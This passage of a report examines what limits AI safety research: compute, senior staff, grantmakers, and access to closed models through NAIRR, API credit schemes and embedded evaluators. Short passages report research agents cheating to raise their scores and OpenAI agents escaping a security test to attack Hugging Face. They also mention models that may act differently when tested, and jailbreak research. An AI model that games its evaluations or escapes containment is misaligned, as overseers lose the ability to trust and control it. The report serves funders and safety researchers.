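The estimate may be wrong in either direction. Well-funded groups have more GPUs, but also more experienced staff and wider networks, all of which attract citations. When Chen, Bao and colleagues controlled for authors' past citations, publishing experience and institutional standing, the estimate fell only from 3.1 points to 2.7 in the papers with enough data. But they could not measure every difference between rich and poor groups, and they warn against treating the result as causal.

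Looking only at accepted papers could understate the benefit of compute. Reviewers may accept a paper with small experiments only if its idea is strong, but accept a weaker idea if the experiments are impressive. Accepted low-compute papers would then have better ideas on average, and the citations they receive for those ideas would make compute appear less useful than it is. The data also leaves out projects that failed for lack of GPUs.

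The measure of compute is also crude. It records the largest set of chips a paper mentions, so a project that used eight A100s for an afternoon counts the same as one that used them for three months. Studies that use commercial models through an API, including many safety evaluations, may have no GPUs to report.

Even a perfect estimate of the average effect could mislead a funder. Suppose ten projects have equal output and equal numbers of chips, but two are short of chips and eight are short of people. Doubling everyone's chips might double the output of the two and do nothing for the others, for an average gain of only 20%. A funder who could identify the two projects would get the same total gain with a fifth of the extra chips. A weak average effect is therefore a poor argument against giving more compute to a project that can show it needs it, although it is a good argument against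 giving more to every researcher.

A safety funder may care little about citations. A replication showing that a popular safety method doesn't work could be worth spending a lot of compute on, even if few papers cite it.

### What safety organisations say they lack

Evidence on safety researchers themselves is mostly about hiring. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for people entering the field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewer, John Teichman, concluded that technical organisations were short of senior people who could supervise others. Many juniors want to join, but even when there is money to hire more of them, each senior researcher can mentor only a few before the quality of supervision drops. Organisations therefore look for people who can already work alone.

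None of this suggests that GPUs are the main problem, but the interviews were about talent, so the interviewees had little reason to bring up GPUs. MATS describes the results as impressions, and it has an interest in the subject because it raises money to train researchers. The interviewees did suggest using compute to train people. They wanted fellows to practise on shared clusters and large codebases so that they would arrive with the engineering skills employers need.

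A 2026 review of the evidence on hiring, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reaches the same conclusion about senior researchers and adds that research managers are especially hard to find. It relies heavily on the MATS interviews, so it is only partly independent support, and it warns that many of its sources are outdated or unreliable. It also forecasts that fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. Compute may do little for the many graduates without anyone to tell them which experiments are worth running.

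Money is harder to assess because philanthropists and researchers see different sides of the problem. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, lukeprog (2026), a staff member at Coefficient Giving, expected the funder to give about $1 billion to AI projects that year. He wrote that much of the money available to the field could not be spent until someone found and checked projects. Coefficient Giving had closed an open call for proposals, partly because its staff were busy looking for founders to start new organisations.

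The post was a job advertisement, and several readers disputed it. The writer Scott Alexander replied that he could immediately name five organisations that could make good use of an extra $10 million. Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, estimated that the field had about 1,400 full-time workers and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker, which he thought should be manageable. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that 1,400 was probably too low, and that finding or creating new projects takes much longer than renewing old grants. lukeprog accepted that good organisations could still be short of money, in some cases because his team had no time to assess them.

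A field can therefore have billions of dollars and still contain small teams that can't pay their staff. For an unknown researcher, a shortage of grantmakers has the same effect as a shortage of money. This favours public compute schemes, which bring their own reviewers and might reach people busy philanthropists overlook, though those people would still need someone to pay them.

An applicant's budget depends on what the applicant already has and whom it is asking, even though budgets seem like more solid evidence than opinions. Geodesic Research made one request for salaries and another almost entirely for compute, so a funder who saw only one could misjudge what the organisation lacked overall.

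The only poll directly about bottlenecks in safety work is weak evidence. In Bhatia (2026), *What AI practitioners told us about the real bottleneck in AI development*, the research platform Prolific reports that 15% of respondents named compute and resource constraints as the biggest bottleneck in safety and alignment, behind human feedback (30%), evaluation (24%) and gaps in theory (22%). Prolific sells access to people who provide human feedback, so it has a commercial interest in the top answer.

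Prolific surveyed more than 320 people in frontier laboratories, large companies and start-ups, and used only the answers from the 121 with direct experience of AI systems. It doesn't say how it recruited them, how it worded the question or how many of them worked on safety. Fifteen per cent of 121 is about 18 people. Even if the sample were random, the real share could plausibly be from 9% to 21%. The answer also combines compute with other resources, and hiring isn't among the four main answers. The poll should carry almost no weight in a decision about compute for independent researchers.

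### Whether automated research makes compute scarcer

If AI systems can do the work of researchers, a shortage of people may matter less and a shortage of chips more. In the simple formula from the first section, cheap AI agents would raise the limit set by the supply of people until chips were the only limit.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has tested part of this argument. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that "Today's alignment progress is bottlenecked by human researchers." They had access to a large AI company's computers, so it makes sense that people were the scarcer input. A nonprofit with four GPUs could have the opposite problem. They asked nine Claude agents to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The problem has a clear score, where 1 means that the strong model does as well as if it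 had learned from correct labels. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000 in compute and API calls.

A larger Anthropic study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to work on ten known faults, such as deception and flattery, in small open-weight models. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing their results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one H200 chip. The agents' methods reduced all ten faults, including on tests the agents had not seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

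For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven faults for which people had submitted ideas, taking an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. On deception, the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, according to Anthropic's summary. But the human researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

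The costs show what might become scarce. An agent cost about $4 an hour in API calls, while Anthropic paid the human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would therefore cost $960. Training 150 methods would take about 75 H200-hours, or $340 at the September 2026 market price, plus some time for testing. The whole search would cost little more than the $1,200 paid to one human researcher for eight hours.

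Automated searches like these would make a public allocation more valuable to a small independent team. Even if each agent reserved its own GPU for all 48 hours, 10,000 GPU-hours would be enough for about 40 searches, far more than a few people could design and run by hand. But the agents would also need about $38,000 of API calls, which the allocation wouldn't cover. The team would have to find that money elsewhere or use an open-weight model as the agent, which might be less capable and would use up some of the GPU-hours.

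How far this applies depends on the kind of research. Both studies used problems where a computer could score each attempt. Much safety research can't be scored this way, such as judging whether an argument that a model is safe is sound. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), published three months before the August study, warns that agents could make systematic errors in such work that neither people nor other agents notice, leading to false confidence that a model is safe. The August study neither confirms nor refutes this, because it used faults that existing benchmarks could measure.

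Even when results can be scored, people still have to design the tests and check that the agents haven't cheated. An AI monitor found cheating attempts in 2.4% of the August study's runs, including resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. Wen, Qiu and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. When they tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, it made no measurable difference. Some of the people MATS interviewed said that experienced engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors, who often accept bad code. If they are right, automation will replace some junior work and increase the demand for senior researchers, who are already scarce.

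For now, the argument is strongest for a team that already has a trusted test and an experienced researcher to supervise the agents. That team could soon run short of chips and API money. A team without the test and the researcher would mostly produce more results that nobody can check.

### Questions to ask an applicant

The following questions can show a funder what a particular project lacks, which no survey can do, as long as the funder asks for records where they exist. Records matter because applicants to a compute scheme have an obvious reason to say they need compute.

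1. *If your budget doubled, in cash, what would you buy first?* An applicant who names a salary probably needs a grant more than an allocation.
2. *Which experiment did you cancel or shrink in the past year, and what was missing?* A good answer gives the size of the model, the number of GPUs the team had and the number it needed.
3. *How many GPU-hours did you use last month, and how long did your jobs wait?* Idle machines suggest that something else is missing. If the waits occur only before conference deadlines, a few days of rented time may be enough.
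4. *What would you do with half the hours you are asking for, and with twice as many?* This comes closest to testing for a binding constraint. If half the hours would answer the same question almost as well, the extra compute adds little.
5. *Who will run the experiments, who will supervise them, and who is paying them until the award ends?* If the applicant can't name these people, much of the allocation may go unused.
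6. *Can you download every model you need to study?* If not, the project may need access from the developer, which no number of GPU-hours can replace.
7. *Will AI agents do any of the work?* If so, the funder should ask how the team will score their results, who will check the scores and who will pay for the API calls.

The answers may show that the applicant's shortage is narrower than it thinks. Suppose a university group with four A100s asks for 10,000 GPU-hours to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model. Its records show that the chips are idle most nights, but that it had to cancel an earlier experiment because the model didn't fit in their memory. Like the fine-tuning project costed earlier, this one needs only about 400 H100-hours, on eight chips at a time. The group does lack compute, but it could rent what it needs for about $1,400.

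## When the missing input is access to a model

A closed model is one whose developer keeps the parameters on its own servers. A researcher with 10,000 GPU-hours on a public computer can't load such a model to study it directly. Training a replica isn't realistic either. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5. At 40% utilisation, that would take about 47 million H100-hours, or 4,700 awards of 10,000 hours each. The replica also might not behave like the original.

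### Levels of access

What an outsider can find out about a closed model depends on how much of it the developer exposes.

| Level of access | What the researcher can do | Safety questions it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Type questions into the product that ordinary users see | What kinds of failure might a user run into? |
| API | Send thousands of automated requests, write the model's instructions and give it tools | How often does the model deceive users or break rules? Which prompts defeat its safeguards? |
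| Output probabilities | See how likely the model was to write each possible next token | How close did it come to a different answer? |
| Fine-tuning | Train the hosted model further on chosen examples | Can a little training remove the safeguards or bring out a hidden ability? |
| Activations | Read and change the model's internal calculations | Does the model recognise that it is being tested, and does that change what it does? |
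| Full parameters | Run, alter and retrain the model without anyone's permission | All of the above, and what could someone do who fully controlled the model? |

Public GPU time helps only with the last row. At every other level of access, the model runs on the developer's chips, and the researcher needs permission or money to use it.

Each level of access makes some questions much easier to answer. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering "yes" to a question where "yes" would be dangerous. A researcher with ordinary API access would have to ask about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing a "yes" at least once. A researcher who could see the full list of output probabilities would need only one request. However, APIs that return probabilities usually return them only for the few most likely tokens, and this method works less well for long answers, which can be dangerous in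 many different ways.

API access also lets researchers see what a model does but not why. A model that behaves well throughout a test may be safe, or it may have noticed that it was being tested. Its activations offer some evidence about which is true, although researchers still disagree about how to interpret them.

A model's parameters describe only the finished model, so a researcher who has all of them still can't see the training data, the earlier versions saved during training, or how the company monitors the model when its own staff use it. A researcher who wants to know whether a company's safeguards work needs access to the company as well as the model.

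### The 2022 proposal to offer models as well as chips

In 2022, Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane argued in *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* that NAIRR, then still a plan, should give researchers access to models as well as to compute and data. They expected the cost of training a leading model to keep rising, so most academics would have to study or adapt models that others had trained. They also expected developers to stop publishing parameters, partly to make money from their models and partly to prevent misuse. A national resource that offered only compute and data would then leave researchers without the models they most needed to study.

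They proposed structured access, which is controlled use of a hosted model that can go beyond what an ordinary API allows. NAIRR would build a platform that hosted some models and passed requests for others to developers who preferred to host their own. The platform would support fine-tuning and interpretability research, require a separate application for models that were easy to misuse, and monitor for suspicious activity. Researchers could spend their NAIRR compute budgets on API calls, including calls to models hosted elsewhere. In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues similarly asked the British government to help academics get access to large models.

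The strongest evidence for the proposal was that such research cost so little. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that a study of anti-Muslim bias in OpenAI's GPT-3 had needed less than $100 of compute. They assumed up to 10,000 prompts and 10,000 answers of about 20 tokens each, or 400,000 tokens in total. At OpenAI's price of $0.06 per 1,000 tokens, that came to $24. Training one large model of the time cost roughly $9.5 million, enough to give each of the 19,000 or so AI doctoral students in the US $500 for compute.

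Most of their predictions have held for the leading American companies. Epoch AI's data lists GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as available only through an API. The same is true of Muse Spark from Meta, which had published the parameters of its earlier Llama models. Training has become far more expensive. Asking a model simple questions is still cheap, but they did not anticipate long agentic evaluations like the one priced earlier, which are much more expensive.

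They were also right that getting developers to cooperate would be the hardest part. They suggested paying companies, promising strong security, and expecting anyone who trained a model on NAIRR's computers to share it through the platform. The last idea gives a government little leverage over frontier companies, which have far more chips than NAIRR and don't need its computers.

Letting researchers spend compute budgets on API calls amounts to a cash grant with extra rules, but some schemes, such as UKRI's entry route, don't hand out cash. Allowing applicants to exchange a small part of an award for API calls would make such a scheme useful to evaluators, whom it now excludes. This would send public money to the companies under study, but any funder who pays for API calls also pays these companies, and the sums are small compared with their revenue.

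### How far open-weight models have closed the gap

Anderljung and colleagues' case is weaker now because other companies, many of them Chinese, publish the parameters of very capable models. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It measured the lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

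An earlier Epoch AI estimate, from October 2025, was a lag of three months and 7 points. The difference between the estimates may mean nothing, since the uncertainty range for a single model's score is often about 10 points wide. The lag also varies between releases. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier.

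Open models are further behind in some areas that matter for safety. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that they trail by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The lag also grows during a project, so a team that started with the best open model and worked for four months, about the median in Hao and colleagues' survey, could finish with results on a model eight months behind the frontier.

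An eight-month lag is harmless for many questions. A researcher who wants to know how flattery arises during training, or whether a probe can detect a lie, needs a model capable enough to show the behaviour. For this kind of work, an allocation and an open-weight model provide every level of access in the table. The lag matters most to researchers asking whether the newest models have gained dangerous capabilities.

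Open-weight models are also worth studying for their own sake, because nobody can withdraw them once they are public. The same Epoch AI page describes a test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

### Which findings carry over to closed models

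There is little evidence on this, and the two Anthropic studies described earlier support different conclusions. Methods from one also worked on larger open models, but an idea from the other made no measurable difference to a production model.

Findings that something is possible probably carry over best from open models to closed ones. If fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes several open models deceptive, the developers of closed models have good reason to check theirs. Methods can carry over too, such as a way of training a sparse autoencoder or a set of questions that exposes a fault, but a trained autoencoder works only with the model whose activations it learned from.

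The rate of a behavior in an open model is a poor guide to its rate in Claude or GPT, because each company trains its models differently. If an open model lies to users in 5% of conversations, Claude or GPT may lie much more or less often. Researchers also can't use open models to test whether a company's filters and monitoring work, since an open model downloaded onto a publicly funded computer runs without them.

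Researchers can check some of this cheaply. A team that finds a behaviour in an open model can test for it in closed models through their APIs, as in the black-box evaluation costed earlier. The test would show whether the closed models behave the same way, but not whether the cause is the same. A few hundred dollars spent on API calls could therefore make an allocation worth tens of thousands much more useful.

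Much safety research needs no privileged access. OpenAI announced $7.5 million for independent projects in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, where it wrote that work depending on frontier models and a lot of compute is often hard for outsiders. It also wrote that laboratories have no special advantage in many other kinds of research, including theoretical work. OpenAI has some interest in this division of labour, which leaves the study of its models largely to its own staff.

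Anthropic's fellowship is better evidence. Anthropic tells applicants that fellows work with its mentors for four months but mainly use open-source models and public APIs. Over 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts produced papers. Anthropic could have given them internal models, though security may be one reason it usually doesn't. Its mentors also presumably choose projects that suit public tools.

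### Shared access to the internals of large open models

Researchers may be allowed to download a model but lack the hardware to run it. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters, which need 470 gigabytes at two bytes each. That would fill six H100s before the model had processed any text, so a team would normally reserve eight. If an interpretability researcher kept them for 50 hours a week over eight weeks, as in the earlier example, the experiments alone would use 3,200 GPU-hours, worth $11,200. The chips would be idle for much of that time.

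The NSF-funded National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) avoids this waste by letting many researchers share one running copy of a model. A researcher writes a short program stating which activations to record or change. The service runs the model with those changes and sends back the results. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* presents this as a way to inspect and modify very large open models without hosting them.

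Northeastern University developed NDIF with the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. The project's website now describes the service as available, with free remote access. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* says it uses NAIRR resources and DeltaAI, a computer at the Illinois centre. NSF describes NDIF as a service for US researchers, so people elsewhere should check whether they can use it, and everyone should check that it currently hosts the model they need.

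NDIF is close to the platform that Anderljung and colleagues wanted, except that its models are open. It suits experiments that run a model many times and examine its internals. A project that trains autoencoders on a billion tokens or changes the model's parameters will probably still need its own GPU-hours.

Other public bodies have begun to host models. Jamison (2026) reports in *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community* that the US government's Argonne National Laboratory launched a service in May with models from Google, Meta and OpenAI. All three companies have published open-weight models, so the service may not include any closed ones.

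### API credits from the developers

Free API credit is the easiest help to apply for when the model is closed. Anthropic and OpenAI offer similar amounts on different terms. The terms in the table come from Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) and from OpenAI's programme page and *Researcher Access Program FAQ*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Usual amount | $1,000, rarely more | Up to $1,000 |
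| Topics | AI safety and alignment work that Anthropic considers high priority | Responsible deployment, reducing risks and effects on society |
| Who can apply | Researchers in countries where Claude is available | People affiliated with a university or research organisation, and nonprofits doing research, in supported countries |
| When it decides | First Monday of each month | March, June, September and December, with credits some weeks later |
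| Models | Standard public models | Any public model |
| Time limit | None stated | 12 months, with no extension |

A $1,000 credit would pay for the black-box evaluation twice but cover only 4% of the agentic one. The credit also buys only the second level of access in the table above. Anthropic's programme excludes unreleased models and fine-tuning.

Applications may have low odds of success. Anthropic says it sometimes gets thousands in a week and can't reply to the applicants it turns down. OpenAI says it particularly wants to help people with little money or institutional support, yet its rules exclude anyone without an affiliation. Researchers who change institutions lose their credits and have to apply again.

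It is also unclear whether OpenAI still runs its programme. Its page was taking applications in August 2026, but *OpenAI for Startups*, an entry in an independent directory, listed the route as discontinued in September. The directory may be wrong, but applicants should check that the form is open before relying on the programme.

OpenAI has a much larger offer for scientists in general. *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) promises free access for 100,000 researchers at selected institutions. This may help safety researchers with coding and reading, but a chat product is a poor tool for running controlled tests on a model.

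### The lack of a safe harbour

Safety researchers often have to do things that a developer's rules forbid, such as trying to get instructions for a weapon out of a model. Neither company's access programme includes a safe harbour, which is a promise not to suspend or sue people who break those rules in good faith.

Anthropic tells participants that they get no exemption from its usage policy and that it will act against accounts whose prompts break the rules too often. However, people who work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption for them, and people who study jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) can apply to a bug bounty programme, which pays for reports of flaws. OpenAI also holds researchers to its normal policies and invites those who think it has suspended them by mistake to appeal.

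These terms favour researchers who already have a good relationship with the company. An independent team could lose its account halfway through a study, and public compute or API money would not restore its access. A government scheme could help by negotiating an exemption for every project it approves, since it would already have checked who the researchers are and what they plan to do.

### Evaluators inside the companies

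Developers have shared unreleased models with selected testers for years. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, got access to participating companies' most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. The deepest access now goes to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for weeks or months.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model shortly before release comes too late. Its example is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development than outside tests usually take place. Apollo, which evaluates models for signs of deception, hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the example supports its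 argument.

Anthropic went first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving METR access like an employee's. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can remove narrowly defined details, and METR can object in public.

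Anthropic has already used the right to remove details. On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers have to take a good deal on trust, although METR listed the important kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss.

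OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four research groups, METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the groups may see saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI and can publicly explain the limits on their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review OpenAI's own alignment tests.

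Critics object that OpenAI controls too much. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the company can withhold information from Apollo on grounds such as security or intellectual property, and can choose which employees Apollo speaks to. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

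Evaluators who get more access can still lack the time and people to use it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, and they had six days on site in total. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material to review that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Someone also has to pay the evaluators. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic funds the consultancy Accenture's work directly, while nonprofits in Anthropic's pilots would use their own money. Accenture runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which makes it less independent than a nonprofit with other sources of income. At the $4,200 per person per week implied by Geodesic's budget, a team of six would cost about $440,000 for four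 months. A public funder could pay those wages, but GPU-hours would be little help, because the models stay on the company's computers.

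## Applying to the US National AI Research Resource

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers free time on supercomputers, along with credits for commercial clouds and for models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It can therefore help with some evaluations of closed models, which an ordinary allocation can't. It doesn't pay wages. In September 2026 NSF funded a centre to turn NAIRR from a pilot into a lasting service.

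### Supercomputers, donated credits and a shared portal

NAIRR offers a single way to apply for machines and services that other organisations run. It has no computers of its own. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) counts 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners among the contributors.

Federal agencies support the supercomputers. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), a webinar for applicants, lists five systems with a total of 1,360 H100s or closely related chips. Most of these are in Vista in Texas (608) and DeltaAI in Illinois (456). Researchers can also apply for about 870 A100s, for older GPUs, and for unusual AI processors from companies such as Cerebras, though they may have to adapt their code to use these processors. NAIRR projects share some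 of the machines with users of ACCESS, NSF's general programme for sharing its computers.

Companies donate the cloud credits and model access. CloudBank, a service at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, began managing the Amazon and Microsoft credits, according to Dillon (2024), in *National AI Researchers Have the Chance to Access San Diego Supercomputer Center*. The offers change over time. In September 2025, researchers could apply for cloud computing from Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park, but the offers from Amazon, Google and Nvidia were paused. Anthropic and OpenAI also provided model access at that time, and UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026), a university guide updated in February, still lists API credits from both.

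Many projects have depended on donations. By the end of March 2025, 266 projects had resources from federal agencies, 172 had them from industry, and some had both (Antypas, 2025, *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*).

Researchers apply through the NAIRR portal and name the resources they prefer. If reviewers approve the project, a committee with a representative from every provider matches it to a resource. The committee can change the amount or offer a different machine.

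This process could be awkward for safety researchers, because they may want to criticise models made by some of the companies on the committee. Applicants who request only government-funded resources can ask NAIRR to hide their proposals from the private partners. A team that wants OpenAI credits to test OpenAI's models doesn't have that option, so the company may learn of the study before it starts.

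### Who can apply

The lead researcher and anyone else using the resources must work through an eligible organisation physically based in the US. Universities and nonprofits of any size qualify. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, which reproduces the call that opened in May 2024, also lists government agencies and laboratories, as well as start-ups and small businesses with federal grants. Applicants don't have to be US citizens, although some federal facilities restrict access by citizenship.

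A small American safety nonprofit can therefore apply in its own name, but an unaffiliated researcher needs a host to apply, such as a university laboratory or a nonprofit. A fiscal sponsor might also qualify as a host, but the researcher should check this with NAIRR before writing a proposal. NAIRR rejects applications from Gmail and other personal addresses.

NAIRR also asks applicants about any related grants. According to Antypas, its researchers have brought funding from 11 federal agencies, as well as from foundations and nonprofits.

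### Start-up and full requests

Researchers can make two main kinds of request. The table gives the rules as Michael and Middelkoop described them in September 2025. Applicants should check the portal for changes, especially while the new centre takes over.

| | Start-Up request | Full request |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A short project or a test of the team's code, on one resource | A whole research project, on one or more resources |
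| Application | Online form and an optional one-page document | Up to three pages, plus a CV and references |
| Time to decision | Within two weeks | Within three months |
| Length of award | Up to three months | Up to 12 months |
| Amount | Limited by a cap | Depends on the team's estimate and what is available |

University guides can be wrong about these details. UCR Research Computing, for example, says a full proposal is about 5 to 10 pages, but the official limit is three.

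Reviewers consider full requests about once a month, with a cut-off on the 15th. After an award, the provider takes one to three weeks to set up the team's accounts. A team could wait almost four months between submitting a full request and running its first job. Yet NAIRR tells researchers to apply only when they are ready to use the resources immediately, so a team must keep its people and code ready without knowing whether it will receive an allocation.

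The Start-Up route is much better for small experiments. The eight-week interpretability project costed earlier is short enough for the three-month limit, and would fit if the chosen machine's cap is at least 800 GPU-hours. A project that cheap may justify a short form and a two-week wait, but probably not a full proposal. The full pre-training study, at 100,000 GPU-hours, would need a full request.

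NAIRR also arranges Deep Partnerships, in which a company works closely with the researchers on a project. Each partnership has its own deadlines and conditions. These partnerships could suit a team that needs engineering help, although working closely with a developer may make the team appear less independent.

ACCESS is an alternative for teams that NAIRR turns down, and it doesn't require an existing grant either. Allen and Taufer describe allocations ranging from small ones with quick approval to large ones that require competitive review. But NSF's current award for ACCESS ends in 2027.

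### What reviewers look for

At least two reviewers read each full proposal. They judge how well it fits NAIRR's focus areas, whether the team can start soon, whether the method will work, and whether the project needs NAIRR's resources. They also look at the team's experience and its estimate of the hours or credits required.

The estimate takes up about a third of the proposal, and Michael and Middelkoop compare checking it to grading a maths problem. One of their examples is a request for 18,000 node-hours on a machine with four A100s per node, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The applicants cited earlier experiments that had taken about 1,000 or 2,000 GPU-hours each, but didn't say how many experiments they planned to run. At those rates, the request would have covered between 36 and 72.

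A request they rate as excellent is based on a measured run instead. The applicants had trained a similar model in about 500 A100-hours and found that H100s were roughly twice as fast. They listed 200 runs across four tasks and asked for 50,000 GPU-hours, or 250 per run, plus 25,000 hours on another kind of AI chip. At the $3.50 an hour used earlier, the GPU-hours alone would be worth $175,000.

In another of their examples, the applicants requested no GPU time. They requested $16,000 of credits for OpenAI's GPT-4o over a year, to answer questions from users of a public data service. They expected to send 50 million tokens a month at $5 per million and receive 75 million at $15 per million. They put the monthly cost at $1,335, but these figures come to $1,375, so reviewers presumably accept small arithmetic errors.

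The $16,000 in that example would give an evaluator 16 times the usual credit from OpenAI's or Anthropic's own access programme, enough to pay for almost two-thirds of the long agentic evaluation costed earlier. NAIRR has adopted part of the 2022 proposal to offer models as well as chips, although it relies on donations from the developers.

Applicants must also convert their estimates into each provider's units. On Indiana University's Jetstream2, for instance, an hour on one type of GPU machine uses 32 units, so a course that needed 3,000 hours had to request 96,000 units.

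Newcomers find it harder to show that they can work at the scale they propose. Reviewers want evidence from similar jobs, and a team that has only used four GPUs may have none. A Start-Up award lets the team gather that evidence by timing a few small runs on the machine it wants to use. It can then use the results to estimate how much compute the full project will need.

### Why some AI researchers dislike the process

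In May 2024 NSF brought together AI researchers and people who run research computers. *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources* (Gil and Jha, 2024) describes why many AI researchers prefer to use their own machines. An allocation proposal requires them to predict what they will do and what they expect to find, but AI research often changes direction after the first experiments. They also work towards conference deadlines, and a long queue on a shared computer at that time could lose them a publication.

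Learning to use a national supercomputer also takes time. Many research groups already make graduate students maintain their own cluster, and the students may have no easy way to move their work to a national machine. If the group needs only a modest amount of compute, the extra effort may not seem worthwhile.

NAIRR has since added the Start-Up route, which shortens the process for small projects. A team can also request more time through a supplement if its plans grow. But neither change shortens the queue on a busy machine. Antypas acknowledged in 2025 that researchers might need faster and more interactive access. For now, a safety team with a firm deadline should find out how long jobs usually wait on the machine it wants, or keep some cash to rent chips.

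### Reports, publication and unused time

NAIRR asks for little paperwork after an award. Columbia University Information Technology's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* tells researchers to send updates of two or three paragraphs after one month and six months, and a three-page report at the end. NAIRR also publishes the lead researcher's name and affiliation, the project's title and abstract, and the resources it received.

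The requirement that all project results be open and publishable may cause more difficulty. It suits most academic work, but a safety team might discover a reliable way to get weapons instructions out of a model, and publishing the full method would be irresponsible. NAIRR expects teams to share their code, data and other products only "to the extent possible", which may let them hold back dangerous details. A team that expects such results should agree with NAIRR on what it can withhold before it begins.

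Projects must use their resources within 12 months, so they presumably lose any hours left over. A team that wins 10,000 GPU-hours but takes six months to hire an engineer has only six months left to use them. It may do better to delay its application, since NAIRR accepts new requests throughout the year.

### How safety lost its place as the main theme

President Biden's 2023 executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI led to the pilot, and the first call for proposals used the same theme. The NAIRR Pilot said in January 2024 that it was mainly interested in five kinds of work:

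- testing and validating AI systems
- making models more accurate and reliable while controlling bias
- making models easier to interpret and better at protecting privacy
- defending models against adversarial attacks
- checking that models follow societal values and obey safety guarantees

Projects on health care, the environment and education came second, and teams had six months to finish.

NAIRR's emphasis changed within four months. The call that opened in May 2024 had 13 focus areas, only one of which was research on AI safety, reliability, security and privacy. Others included cancer treatment and agriculture. NAIRR also doubled project length to 12 months.

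By September 2025 the list had shrunk to six areas and no longer included the word "safety". The closest area covered AI methods that help scientific discovery and "improve AI interpretability, security and trust". NSF has kept interpretability, security and trust as one of its four goals for the permanent NAIRR.

Most technical safety projects should still fit this list. Someone who studies a model's internal activity can apply under interpretability, and a team that tests safeguards can apply under security. Michael and Middelkoop also give benchmarking models for "capabilities, security, and trust" as an example of what NAIRR is for. But safety applicants no longer have priority over people who want to use AI in biology or engineering, so they compete with a much larger group.

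### How many projects are about safety

The first 35 projects won computing time in May 2024. Twenty-seven used NSF-funded systems and eight used Department of Energy systems, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). The announcement gives no total for safety research, and any total would depend heavily on how that term is defined.

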